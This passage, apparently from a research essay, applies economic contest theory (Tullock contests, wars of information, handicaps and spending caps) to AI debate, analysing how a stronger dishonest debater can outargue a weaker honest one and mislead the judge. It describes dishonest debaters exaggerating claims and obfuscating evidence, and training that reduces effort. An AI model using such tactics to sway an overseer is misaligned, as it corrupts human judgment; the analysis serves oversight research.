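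Other economists dispute the result. Connolly and Rendleman, in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014), argue that the effect disappears once Brown's design is corrected. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2017), estimated that highly ranked players took 0.87 extra strokes in the first round, close to Brown's result. The estimate fell to 0.68 when they added tournaments that Brown had left out. This smaller estimate was no longer significant at the 5% level once they allowed for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament, such as where the holes are.

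Babington and colleagues also looked for the effect among the competitors of Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and of the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. All three were at least as dominant as Woods, but the top-ranked competitors did not reliably do worse against them. Some of the lowest-ranked male skiers were more likely to finish when Maier raced, although this may be because they could study his route in practice.

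Golf is a poor test for debate, whether or not Woods's presence makes other golfers try less. A typical tournament has 144 players and pays about half of them, so a golfer with no hope of beating Woods can still earn more by finishing tenth than twentieth. In the contest model that Babington and colleagues use, a stronger rival always reduces the weaker player's effort when there are only two players, as in a debate, but not always when there are more.

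Darts is closer to debate, because two players meet and only one goes through to the next round. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) studies 4,776 professional matches from 2010 to 2020. It measures ability by each player's average score per three darts over the previous two years. It measures performance over the first nine darts of each leg, when players try to score as many points as possible. The draw matches weaker players with stronger ones largely at random, and a player can't directly interfere with an opponent's throws.

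Underdogs averaged 97.6 points per three darts and favourites 102.3. When the ratio of the two players' abilities rose by one standard deviation, the underdog scored about 0.75 points less. The favourite scored about 0.25 points more, although the theory predicts that favourites ease off too. In the first half of matches, the favourite's gain was nearly as large as the underdog's loss. As the gap in ability widened, the favourite's winning rate rose by more than bookmakers' odds implied.

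Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke under pressure in close matches, or may try harder because losing to a much weaker player would be embarrassing. Neither explanation obviously applies to language models. The underdog's lower score might also reflect nerves, not just reduced effort. Still, the result casts doubt on the model's prediction that both sides cut back equally. If a stronger dishonest side keeps up its effort while the honest side halves its own, the honest side's chance of winning at a fivefold cost disadvantage falls from 29% to 17%.

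Falling behind an equally able opponent can also discourage a contestant. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) describes this as a recognised pattern in multi-round contests, where early results reduce later effort. Its example is the New Hampshire primary, whose result can discourage candidates from competing hard in later states. A debater might react the same way if, after the first round, the judge reported favouring its opponent.

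Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, tested this in a laboratory. Pairs of participants bid in two stages, the higher total bid won, and both paid what they had bid. If a participant leads by 30% of the prize's value after the first stage, theory predicts that each participant will add nothing in the second stage 30% of the time. Participants bid less when the lead was larger, but only once it was large enough, and the drop was smaller than predicted. Those who bid more in the first stage also tended to bid more in the second, although they could not recover their first bids.

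The evidence for discouragement is therefore stronger in two-player contests than in large tournaments, and the effect is modest. The all-pay auction model predicts that a player at a twentyfold disadvantage will withdraw almost completely. None of these studies shows that, but none has a gap in ability nearly that wide. In the darts matches, the average favourite was only about 5% better than the underdog.

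### Is discouragement built into the formula?

Sorokin and Matros (2026) argue in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that Tullock's formula produces discouragement because of its form. In the formula, whenever one side is ahead, more effort by that side makes the other side's next unit of effort less effective, which they call suppression. This holds for every value of r, so a researcher who chooses the formula has already assumed suppression.

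In the opposite case, called empowerment, more effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort more effective. In cycling, the leading rider shields the rider behind from the wind, which makes it easier to keep up. Corporate research can have either effect. Strong patents let the leading company shut its rival out, but weak patents let the rival copy the leader's discoveries and get more out of its own laboratory.

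To allow for both, Sorokin and Matros propose a different contest success function. With x and y as the two sides' efforts, and their parameters relabelled to avoid confusion with the ones above, the first side wins with probability:

½ + (x − y)·(u − w·(x + y) + s·x·y)

Here u sets the return to the first units of effort, w sets how quickly returns fall, and s sets how the two sides' efforts interact. The interaction is called suppression when s is positive and empowerment when s is negative. Under empowerment, a player who falls behind does best by trying harder. When each player knows only its own costs, high-cost players drop out under strong suppression, but nobody drops out under empowerment.

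The new formula shows that discouragement depends on how a contest is assumed to work, but it doesn't show what happens in a debate with a large capability gap. Sorokin and Matros give both players the same cost when costs are known, and draw both costs from the same distribution when they are private. Their formula also gives probabilities below 0 or above 1 when the efforts are too far apart, so they have to cut it off at those limits. They also note that a single number, s, can't represent everything about a real institution.

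In Skaperdas and Vaidya's difference form, the opponent's spending doesn't affect the value of searching for evidence, so a stronger opponent doesn't discourage the honest side. Osório and Luppi's function does produce discouragement, despite its floor, because it is Tullock's formula with r equal to 1, rescaled to a narrower range. With the values used earlier, a fivefold cost disadvantage cuts each side's spending from 0.13V to 0.07V, but the honest side still wins 47% of the time.

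Debate could be suppressive if the stronger side makes so many claims that the judge has less attention for each honest reply, and so each reply has less effect. It could be empowering if every extra false claim gives the honest side something new to disprove, and the judge can easily check the disproof. Experimenters could test which happens by lengthening the dishonest side's speeches and measuring how much one more honest paragraph then changes the judge's opinion.

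### Debaters that do not choose their effort

Most debate experiments leave the debaters little choice about effort. Researchers set the number of rounds, the length of speeches and the number of drafts, and a model gains nothing by using fewer words. The argument for discouragement therefore doesn't apply, and the predicted fall in effort would not happen. The formula for p1 can still hold, because it gives the same result when both sides put in the same fixed amount of effort and one gets more out of each unit.

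*Early Round Upsets and Championship Blowouts* analyses a two-round tournament in which players have a limited amount of effort for both rounds. Underdogs try harder in the first round, while favourites save their effort for the final, so the first round is closer than the players' abilities suggest. Results from American college basketball fit this prediction. After organisers added a rest day between the regional semi-finals and finals, favourites had less need to save energy, and their winning margin in the semi-finals grew by about five points. A weak debater with a limited amount of computation for the whole debate might likewise use most of it early instead of giving up.

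Effort becomes a choice again when rival companies, or a company and a regulator, each fund one side, because each funder must decide whether more computation is worth the money. If the gap is large, the honest side's funder may decide it isn't, unless it cares more about the outcome than the other funder does. If one developer runs both debaters, it can set both budgets, and neither side can withdraw to save money.

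Training can have the same effect without the model deliberately deciding to try less. Suppose a developer rewards debaters for winning, penalises them for each token, and lets them vary how long they reason before speaking. Training would then favour longer reasoning only where the improved chance of winning outweighs the penalty, which is the same comparison that produced the equilibrium.

*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that if a contest has an equilibrium in which each side would do strictly worse with any other effort, it has no other coarse correlated equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of play in which neither side would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. The ratio formula meets the condition for uniqueness when r is at most 1. Learning methods that do at least as well in the long run as the best fixed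 effort must therefore approach the equilibrium calculated above, in which effort is low when the gap is large.

Ordinary training of language models has no such guarantee and may stop long before the models settle. A large gap can slow learning even if debaters lose nothing by trying harder, because the product p1·p2 also limits how much a small improvement changes a debater's chance of winning.

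## What a judge can learn from an unequal exchange of evidence

Anyone who knows how unequal two debaters are can learn something from which one won. The strong debater in the earlier example wins 95% of the time with the true answer and 80% with the false one. Over 200 debates, half with each answer, it wins 175, and its answer is true in 95 of those, or 54%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The weak debater wins only 25, but its answer is true in 20 of them, or 80%.

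The contest formulas give each side's chance of winning, but most leave out how the judge's belief changes during the contest. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models that belief directly. It is about political campaigns in which two parties pay to inform voters, who then choose a policy, but the same steps describe a debate.

### Evidence that flows until one side quits

The judge starts out considering advocate 1's answer and advocate 2's answer equally likely to be true. Evidence then arrives continuously for as long as either advocate pays for it, and everyone sees it. The evidence is unbiased but noisy, so it may favor the wrong answer for a while but favors the true one in the long run. In the basic version, nobody knows the truth in advance. When the evidence stops, the judge picks the more probable answer.

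The evidence adds up to a running total, X, which moves at random but tends to rise if advocate 1 is right and fall if advocate 2 is right. The judge's probability that advocate 1 is right is 1/(1 + e^(−X)), so X is the judge's log odds.

Only the advocate who is behind pays for more evidence. A judge who weighs evidence correctly can't expect the next piece to move their belief in a particular direction, because a judge at 70% who expected it to raise that to 75% should be at 75% already. More evidence therefore can't improve the leader's chance of winning, and it costs money. The trailing advocate is certain to lose if the evidence stops now, so paying for more can be worthwhile.

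Suppose each advocate has a persistence *a*, between 0 and 1, and quits when the probability the judge assigns to its answer falls to (1 − *a*)/2. An advocate with a persistence of 0.8 continues until that probability falls to 10%, while one with a persistence of 0.2 quits at 40%.

The debate can then end at only two beliefs about advocate 1's answer. If advocate 2 quits, the judge is at (1 + a2)/2, and if advocate 1 quits, the judge is at (1 − a1)/2. Let v be advocate 1's chance of winning. Since the belief has no predictable direction, its average at the end must equal the starting value of ½:

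v·(1 + a2)/2 + (1 − v)·(1 − a1)/2 = ½

Solving for v gives:

advocate 1's chance of winning = a1 / (a1 + a2)

This is Tullock's formula with r equal to 1 and persistence in place of effort. The model also gives judge accuracy, which here equals the judge's average confidence in the answer it picks. That confidence is (1 + a2)/2 when advocate 1 wins and (1 + a1)/2 when advocate 2 wins. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives:

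judge accuracy = ½ + a1·a2 / (a1 + a2)

### What unequal persistence costs the judge

If both advocates have a persistence of 0.8, the judge is right 90% of the time. If one has 0.8 and the other 0.2, accuracy falls to 66%, and Bayes' rule shows where the errors are. The strong advocate wins 80% of debates, and after each of those wins the judge is 60% sure that the strong advocate is right. The strong advocate is therefore both right and the winner in 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of all debates. It is right in half of all debates, so it wins 48/50, or 96%, of the debates in which it is right.

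The weak advocate wins the other 20% of debates, and the judge ends those 90% sure that the weak advocate's answer is right. The weak advocate is right and wins in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of all debates. Since it is right in 50% of all debates, it wins 0.18 / 0.5, or 36%, of the time when it is right.

| Persistence of the two advocates | Judge accuracy | First advocate wins when right | Second advocate wins when right |
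|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 81% | 92% | 69% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 66% | 96% | 36% |
| 1 (never quits) and 0.2 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

When one advocate has a persistence of 0.2, the judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 66% if the other advocate is strong. But the whole gain comes from debates in which the strong advocate is right. When the weak one is right, its chance of winning falls from 60% to 36%.

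Even so, the weak advocate has a better chance than in Tullock's contest, where an opponent with unlimited resources always wins. Here the evidence the opponent gathers is unbiased, so it tends to favour the truth. Against an opponent that never quits, an advocate with persistence *a* wins 2a/(1 + a) of the debates in which it is right. If *a* is one third, the advocate holds on until the judge is two-thirds convinced of the false answer, and an honest side that does this wins at least half the time, however long its opponent continues.

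In Elo points, the truth advantage is about 382 when both persistences are 0.8 and 70 when both are 0.2. In the mixed debate it is 226, halfway between the two, and the strong advocate also has a capability advantage of 326 points. A weaker opponent therefore widens the capability gap and also reduces how much being right helps either side.

### Substitutes for the advocates, complements for the judge

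Persistence depends on cost. If k1 measures what evidence costs advocate 1, and winning is worth 1, its expected payoff is:

a1/(a1 + a2) · (1 − k1·a2·ln((1 + a1)/(1 − a1)))

The first term is the chance of winning, and the subtracted term is the expected cost of evidence. Each advocate chooses the persistence that maximises its own payoff, given the other's persistence.

Suppose evidence costs each advocate 0.205. Each then chooses a persistence of about 0.69, and the judge is right 85% of the time. If advocate 2's cost rises to 6.6 times that amount, its persistence falls to 0.2 and its opponent's rises to 0.8. This is the debate in which the judge is right 66% of the time. The judge sees about a third as much evidence as before, and the strong advocate supplies 84% of it.

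An advocate gives up sooner when its opponent persists longer, because it would bear the cost of more evidence and still win less often. A lower cost of evidence therefore helps an advocate in two ways, by encouraging it to continue and by discouraging its opponent. The published abstract reverses the effect of cost on a party's own effort, apparently by mistake. In the 2010 version, Gul and Pesendorfer write that the party with the lower cost provides more information.

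One advocate's persistence helps the judge more when the other advocate's is high. Raising the strong advocate's persistence from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 2.4 percentage points to accuracy if its opponent is at 0.8, but only 0.4 if its opponent is at 0.2. This is because the loser's persistence determines how sure the judge can be of the winner. An opponent at 0.2 quits once the judge is 60% sure that the strong advocate is right, however long the strong advocate would have continued. Making evidence harder for the stronger side to produce, or holding that side to a higher burden of proof, can therefore help the judge.

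Making evidence cheaper for both sides changes their chances of winning, unlike in Tullock's formula. If evidence costs both advocates a tenth as much and the 6.6-fold difference remains, their persistences rise to 0.96 and 0.74. Accuracy rises from 66% to 92%, and the weak advocate wins 85% of the debates in which it is right, up from 36%. Making evidence ten times as informative at the same price has the same effect.

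### Where the judge starts and who can stop

An advocate's quitting point does not depend on where the judge starts, so a judge who already leans towards the strong side has less to learn. With persistences of 0.8 and 0.2, a debate adds 16 percentage points to the accuracy of a judge who starts at 50%. If the judge starts at 55% for the strong advocate, the debate adds only 8 points, for an accuracy of 63%. At 60%, where the Pashkov judge started, the weak advocate gives up before producing any evidence.

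What the judge learns also depends on the rule for ending the debate. In the war of information, evidence continues until neither advocate is willing to provide more. If either could end the debate alone, whichever was ahead would do so immediately. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) studies such rules for groups that gather evidence together. When any member can stop the search, the group learns too little even by its members' own standards, and conflicting interests make this worse. Adding competing persuaders gives the audience more information if all must agree to stop.

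AI debates rarely work exactly like this, because both sides usually speak in every round and neither can quit. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) shows that some of the model's features don't matter much. In its version, both players lose utility throughout the fight, and a player loses more by fighting on as events turn against it. Each player still surrenders at a single threshold, and there is still only one equilibrium. If events move extremely slowly, the stronger player wins immediately.

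Gieczewski assumes that the contest does not tend to return to the middle. A debate might violate this assumption if a good reply usually cancels the point before it, as when two debaters keep offering opposite readings of the same remark.

### When one advocate knows the truth

In the debates so far, neither advocate knows which answer is right. Gul and Pesendorfer also consider a debate in which only advocate 1 knows, and everyone is aware of this. Advocate 1's decision to continue is then itself evidence for the judge.

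In the equilibrium they focus on, advocate 1 never quits when it is right, so if it quits, the judge knows it was wrong. When it is wrong, it continues until the judge's belief in its answer falls to a certain level, and from then on it quits at random. If it always quit at that level, continuing would prove that it was right, so it would want to continue even when wrong. The judge would learn nothing from its continuing if it never quit. It quits just often enough that continuing offsets any further evidence against it, which keeps the judge's belief at or above that level until it quits.

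Advocate 2 behaves as it would against an opponent that never quits. The debate therefore ends either with the judge at (1 + a2)/2 for advocate 1 or, if advocate 1 quits, at zero. For the average to be ½, advocate 1 must win with probability 1/(1 + a2). It wins every debate in which it is right, which is half of them, and the rest of its wins come from the half in which it is wrong. So:

informed advocate's chance of winning when wrong = (1 − a2)/(1 + a2)

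An informed liar wins 67% of the time if a2 is 0.2 and 11% of the time if a2 is 0.8. The formula does not include how hard it is for the liar to produce evidence. Making this harder ends the debate sooner but leaves the judge equally well informed.

Whether it helps the judge for an advocate to know the truth depends on which advocate knows it. With the costs that produced persistences of 0.8 and 0.2, if the strong advocate learns the truth, the weak one gives up more easily and its persistence drops to 0.17. The strong advocate then wins 71% of the time when it is wrong, up from 64%, and the judge's accuracy falls from 66% to 64%. If the weak advocate learns the truth instead, it wins every debate in which it is right. The strong advocate wins only 77% of the time when it is right, down from 96%, but the judge's accuracy still rises to 89%.

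This is the most hopeful result in the model for a weak honest side, but it holds only if the honest side knows that it is right and the judge knows that the honest side knows this. A language model that believes a false answer would persist just as an honest one does. Debaters must also lose something by continuing and be able to concede, or the judge learns nothing from their persistence. A debate with a fixed number of rounds therefore removes this signal. There are also equilibria in which the judge treats refusal to quit as a sign of lying, so even an advocate who is right may sometimes give up. Game theorists usually reject these equilibria because they rest on implausible beliefs about unexpected behaviour.

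### When the advocates choose what to show

Gul and Pesendorfer allow for unfair advocates but assume that the audience understands the advocates' motives and corrects for any distortion, so that what remains is unbiased. Debate therefore cannot make a judge who does this less accurate on average. If debate did make the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment less accurate, that judge may not have corrected enough.

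Correcting for an unequal exchange is harder when the advocates decide which evidence to reveal. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) considers a body that divides exposure between two camps, one wanting a high decision and the other a low one. Suppose four-fifths of the evidence is 4s and the rest is 9s, so the average is 5. If one camp shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and each fills half the display, the displayed evidence averages 6.5, because the camp with less support gets as much room as the camp with more. If exposure that a camp declines to use stays unused, the two sides can end up with unequal amounts of speech, and the decision can be correct. Equal word limits in a debate could mislead a judge in the same way if both sides always fill them.

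Advocates who cannot hide evidence can still choose how to interpret it. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) describes a case in which the plaintiff, the defendant and the court all see the same evidence. Each side proposes an interpretation, meaning a statistical model of how the evidence came about, and the court adopts one of them. Damages equal the average value under the chosen model, so the plaintiff wants a high average and the defendant wants a low one.

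The court tries to pick the interpretation under which the evidence is more likely, but it judges this with some error. If the two likelihoods are LP and LD, then:

plaintiff's chance of winning = LP^λ / (LP^λ + LD^λ)

This is Tullock's formula again, with likelihood in place of effort and λ in place of r. When λ is 0, the court is equally likely to choose either interpretation. When λ is 1, it chooses each interpretation with the probability Bayes' rule gives it from equal priors. As λ grows without limit, the probability that the court chooses the likelier interpretation approaches 1.

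If a court never makes mistakes, both sides have to argue for the most likely interpretation. When one side moves away from it, the other can win every time by proposing something slightly more likely. If the court does make mistakes, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, because a less likely claim sometimes wins and benefits its side more when it does.

Froeb and colleagues work through a case with two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most likely average is 0.349. With λ at 1, the plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, so the average award is 0.362, about 4% too high. Individual verdicts are much less accurate, either 45% too high or 28% too low.

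The evidence here lies towards the low end of the scale, which favours the defendant, and the plaintiff loses more often than it wins. The average award still leans towards the plaintiff, because the plaintiff has more room to exaggerate before its story becomes implausible and so makes the more extreme claim.

The plaintiff also proposes a model with about twice the variance of the defendant's, in effect arguing that the evidence is too noisy to show much. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy, and it should carry over to AI debate better than the exaggeration does. A debater that defends an assigned answer and earns the same reward for any win has a reason to make unfavourable evidence look uninformative, but no reason to make its claim more extreme.

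As λ rises, the bias shrinks and both sides' claims move towards the most likely interpretation. The bias also shrinks as evidence accumulates, because the likelihood then falls more steeply on either side of that interpretation.

### If one side is also better at interpreting

Froeb and colleagues set aside differences in the advocates' capabilities, but their formula can include them. Suppose likelihood falls away from the best interpretation in a symmetrical bell curve, and measure each claim by its distance from the centre in standard deviations. Suppose too that the stronger side's interpretation seems to the judge some multiple as likely as it really is. With λ at 1, the equilibrium is:

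| How much likelier the strong side's story seems | Strong side's claim | Weak side's claim, in the other direction | Strong side wins | Average error in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 times | 1.19 | 0.84 | 58% | 0.34 |
| 10 times | 1.69 | 0.59 | 74% | 1.10 |

If both sides kept their claims at 1.00, a side with a tenfold advantage would win 91% of the time. It wins only 74% of the time because it uses much of its advantage to claim more. Win rates can therefore understate how much strength distorts the result when debaters have a stake in the answer itself, as two companies arguing over the size of a risk might.

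When the stronger side has a twofold advantage, this error grows as the judge becomes more discerning, from 0.34 at λ = 1 to 0.65 at λ = 4, and approaches 1.18 for a judge who makes no random mistakes. Such a judge reliably picks the story that seems likelier, and the stronger side can make an exaggerated story seem as likely as the best one. Four times as much evidence halves the error if the stronger side's advantage is a fixed bonus for the whole case. The error remains if the stronger side can make every new item seem to fit its story better than it does.

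## Handicaps, head starts and limits on resources

The designer of a debate can't handicap the dishonest side, because a designer who knew which side that was wouldn't need the debate. Usually the designer can see only which debater has the stronger record and which role each one plays, such as author or critic. Any rule meant to help a weaker honest side therefore has to depend on strength or role, so it helps the same debater just as much when that debater defends a false answer.

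*Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2009) distinguishes a handicap, which cuts a contestant's score by a fixed percentage, from a head start, which adds a fixed bonus. A third option is a resource cap, which limits the resources either side may use.

### What a handicap can restore

The strong debater in the earlier example wins 95% of the time with the true answer and 80% with the false one. A handicap of 376 Elo points cancels the capability gap and leaves the truth advantage of 135 points in place. Each debater then wins 69% of the time when it has the true answer, up from 20% for the weak debater and down from 95% for the strong one.

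One way to apply this handicap is to divide the judge's odds for the strong debater by 8.7, so that a judge who is 90% convinced by it counts as 51% convinced. Another is to weaken the debater itself, for example by giving it fewer drafts to choose from. If each halving of the number of drafts lowered its rating by 60 points, going from 32 drafts to one would lower it by 300.

A designer might adjust the handicap on each question until each debater wins half the time. This takes 512 points when the strong debater has the true answer and 241 when it has the false one. Each verdict is then equally likely to go either way, so only the size of the handicap indicates which answer is true.

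A 50% win rate averaged over many questions is safer, but only if the strong debater has the true answer half the time. If debaters choose their own answers, the stronger one will probably be right more often. Suppose it is right on 70% of questions. Without a handicap, the judge is right 72.5% of the time. A handicap of 376 points lowers this to 69%, and one of about 435 points, which equalises the overall win rates, lowers it to 65%. In this case a debater's strength is evidence that its answer is true, and a handicap removes some of that evidence. But without a handicap, the weak debater loses four out of five debates in which it is right.

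### Telling strength from truth by swapping sides

To set the right handicap, the designer has to measure the debaters' strength separately from the advantage of defending the truth, which can be done by having the same two debaters argue a question repeatedly and swap answers. Suppose the strong debater's results give it a lead of 512 points when it defends answer X and 241 when it defends answer Y. The capability gap is half the sum, about 376 points, and the advantage of defending X is half the difference, about 135. If the debaters benefit from the truth by different amounts, the second figure is the average of their benefits.

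Neither calculation needs an answer key. The designer can treat whichever answer is easier to defend as the verdict, if they trust that the truth advantage is positive on that question. But finding out which answer is easier takes many debates. For a gap between 95% and 80% to equal two standard errors, the debaters must argue the question about 37 times each way. With the capability gap removed, the win rates are 69% and 31%, and about 13 times each way is enough.

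A single swap also helps if the designer accepts an answer only when it wins both debates. In the example, the true answer wins both debates 19% of the time and the false answer 4%. In the other 77% of cases, one debater wins with both answers, which shows only that it was more persuasive. The designer therefore accepts an answer to 23% of questions, and 83% of those answers are right. The 376-point handicap raises the share of questions with an accepted answer to 57%, but the share of those answers that are right stays at 83%.

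These figures treat the two debates as independent, but the same misleading quotation could fool the judge twice. Swapping also can't correct a mistake that both debaters share. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, so if both debaters believe the false answer, it may look easier to defend.

### The bias that produces the most effort

Economists who study handicaps usually want contestants to try as hard as possible. In the ratio formula, each side's effort is r·V·p1·p2, where V is the value of winning and p1 and p2 are the two sides' chances of winning. Multiplying the weaker side's effort by a weight changes these chances but not the formula. Since p1·p2 is largest when both chances are 50%, the weight that produces the most effort is the one that makes the contest even, and each side's effort is then r·V/4.

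*Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (Nti, 2004) likewise finds that the designer should discount the effort of the player who values the prize more, so that this player has to compete hard. *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2013) derives the best bias for contests with any number of players. *On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) shows that the rule of even odds holds only for two players. With three or more, the best design may give the strongest player the lowest chance of winning.

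Fu and Wu also prove that a designer who can choose the weights gains nothing from adding head starts, as long as effort never has increasing returns. But Kirkegaard finds that in an all-pay auction where contestants don't know each other's strength, a head start for the weak contestant benefits whoever receives the effort, while a handicap on the strong one may not.

The weight that maximizes effort can make the verdict less accurate. Suppose again that being right doubles a debater's odds, r is 1, and the honest side's costs are five times its opponent's. If the honest side's effort is given a weight of 2.5, each side spends 0.25V and wins half the time. A weight of 5 offsets the difference in costs but preserves the advantage of being right. Each side then spends slightly less, 0.22V, but the honest side wins 67% of the time.

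A designer who doesn't know the answer could still make this mistake by adjusting the weight on one question until the debaters work hardest. The conflict disappears if the designer must use one weight for all questions and each debater is right half the time, because a weight of 5 then produces both the most effort and the highest average accuracy. Fu and Wu treat picking the better contestant as a separate goal that the designer can value alongside effort.

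### A head start in professional darts

The 4,776 darts matches that Brox and Goller studied include a natural head start. The player who throws first in a leg never gets fewer darts than the opponent. Players take turns starting legs, and since the maximum number of legs is odd, whoever starts the first leg keeps an advantage over the whole match.

Each player throws one dart at the centre of the board to decide who starts. Better players win this throw more often, so Brox and Goller control for the ability gap, world ranking, experience, individual player, tournament and round. When the underdog started, the favourite was about 7.5 percentage points less likely to win. At the favourites' average win rate of 66.5%, that is equivalent to losing roughly 60 Elo points.

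Underdogs also played better when they started, scoring about 0.69 more points per three darts. That nearly makes up for the 0.75 points they lose when the ability gap widens by one standard deviation. Favourites scored 0.23 points less, which is not statistically significant. The underdogs' gain was 0.84 points in the most uneven third of matches and 0.45 in the most even third, where it was not statistically significant. However, the effect of starting on who won was smallest in the most uneven third, at 4.5 percentage points.

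The study supports the idea that a head start encourages the weaker side without making the stronger side relax. But a player who wins the opening throw may just be in good form that day, and the study's controls don't measure that.

### Why a spending cap can raise spending

A designer can impose a resource cap without knowing which debater is stronger, because the limit is the same for both. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) modeled two lobbyists bidding for a political prize in an all-pay auction, and showed that such a cap can make them spend more in total.

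Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the stronger side and 4 to the weaker one. Without a cap on spending, the weaker side spends nothing in 60% of contests and wins 20% of all contests. On average, the stronger side spends 2 and the weaker side 0.8, a total of 2.8.

With a cap of 1.9, the stronger side can no longer outbid a weaker side that spends the maximum. If the weaker side matches the cap, it wins half the time, which is worth 2 to it, more than the 1.9 it spends. A lower bid would lose for certain, so both sides spend exactly 1.9 and tie. This raises total spending to 3.8 and the weaker side's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. Total spending approaches 4 as the cap approaches 2.

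Only a tight cap has this effect. With a cap of 3, the stronger side spends the full 3 in half of contests and the weaker side stays out of 60% of them. Average spending and the chances of winning are the same as without a cap. With a cap below 1.4, both sides still tie but spend less in total than without a cap.

Che and Gale count the weaker side's higher chance of winning as a loss if society benefits more when the prize goes to whoever values it more. They accept that this assumption can fail, for example when a company lobbies against a large group of consumers who each leave the effort to others. The assumption also fails in debate, because how much a debater gains from winning is not evidence of whether it is right.

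When both sides spend up to the cap, their spending is equal, so the judge's decision depends on other influences. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) finds that a cap always helps the side whose position the politician already prefers, whether that side is strong or weak. By the same logic, a cap on the length of debaters' arguments should help the truth if true arguments look better at equal length, and otherwise help whichever answer the judge already favours.

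A cap on effort can have a large effect. In the earlier all-pay debate, the same effort cost the honest side five times as much as its opponent, but the honest side's effort counted double, and it won 20% of the time. If both sides' effort is capped at the amount that costs the dishonest side 0.2V, the honest side can beat any effort by its opponent with just over half its allowance, and it wins 95% of the time. On questions where the false answer is easier to defend, a cap would help the dishonest side in the same way.

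### Objections to the result

In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on the original article, Kaplan and Wettstein object that rivals can often get round a cap at extra cost. Their examples include the University of Oregon, which followed strict limits on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. If both sides face the same costs, such a cap reduces the bids but leaves total expense and the chances of winning unchanged, because the side willing to bear the greater cost still wins. A word limit may have the same weakness if debaters can spend as much as they like on drafting.

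Che and Gale (2006) replied that a leaky cap still helps the weaker side if it hurts the stronger side more. A lobbyist who is better at raising money relies more on money, so a limit on donations hurts that lobbyist more than a rival who relies on personal effort. Likewise, a cap on computation would weaken a debater most if its advantage comes from computation, and little if it simply knows more. *Caps on political contributions, monetary penalties and politician preferences* (2009) finds that a leaky cap always makes a difference if the politician favours one side. When fines are too small to stop all contributions, a binding cap above zero minimises the influence of money.

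Two other objections concern only total spending. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap always reduces expected spending, calculated before anyone knows how much each side values the prize. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, show that caps never raise total spending in large contests where each unit of effort costs the same. Their result doesn't carry over to debates, because everyone in a large contest faces nearly the same competition, whereas in a two-player contest the weak side faces a strong rival and the strong side a weak one.

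In a laboratory experiment, a cap on bids helped the weaker side less than theory predicts. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, had 240 participants bid in pairs for a prize worth 180 to one and 60 to the other. In theory, a cap of 29 should have raised total bids from 40 to 58, but the total stayed at about 45, because the weaker side's average bid rose from 12.4 to 20.2 while the stronger side's fell from 33.3 to 25.2. The average payoffs imply that the weaker side's share of wins rose from 22% to 35%, short of the predicted 50%. The weaker side bid nothing 22% of the time, although bidding the full 29 would have earned it more.

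Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also tested a looser cap of 53 with different rules for ties. The weaker side won about a quarter of contests when ties were broken evenly, and about two thirds when it was given every tie. Goel and Goyal, who study a different kind of contest, predict that favouring the weaker side in ties makes both sides try harder. In the bidding experiment, however, the stronger side's average bid fell from 35.2 to 27.0. A debate rule that always gave close verdicts to the weaker debater could also overcorrect, and it would help that debater just as much when it was wrong.

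### Caps when the judge makes random errors

A judge who sometimes picks the less well-argued side fits the ratio formula better than the all-pay auction. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Fang that caps do not raise total spending under the ratio formula when r is 1. Caps can still help the honest side. In the next table, two debaters use computation equally well, but the stronger one pays a fifth as much for it. Being right doubles a debater's odds, and r is 1. Each cap limits both sides to the same amount of computation and is stated as the stronger side's cost for that amount.

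| Rule | Weaker side wins when honest | Stronger side wins when honest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 29% | 91% | 60% |
| Cap of 0.10V | 50% | 91% | 70% |
| Cap of 0.083V | 55% | 91% | 73% |
| Cap of 0.05V | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Cap of 0.044V or less | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| No cap, weaker side's effort counts five times | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A cap in the middle of the range gives the best average. Without a cap, the stronger debater spends about 0.20V when it is wrong but only 0.083V when it is right. This is because the contest is closer when the weaker debater is the one who is right, and extra effort is worth more in a close contest. A cap of 0.083V therefore restrains the stronger debater only when it is dishonest, even though the designer can't tell when that is. A tighter cap is better for a weaker debater that is right, but lowers the average.

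This selective effect requires debaters to know which answer is true and to adjust how much computation they use. If both always use their full allowance, any cap gives the honest side 67%. The gap between the debaters must also come from the price of computation. If the stronger debater instead got five times as much argument out of the same computation, an equal cap would leave a weaker honest side at 29%.

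### Raising the stronger side's costs

A designer can make each unit of evidence more expensive instead of imposing a fixed limit. Gul and Pesendorfer analyse this in "The War of Information", with the example of limits on campaign donations, which raise costs most for the party with richer supporters.

Making it harder for the weaker advocate to argue always makes the judge less accurate. Making it harder for the stronger advocate leads the weaker one to keep arguing for longer, but the judge becomes more accurate overall only if the weaker one was giving up very early.

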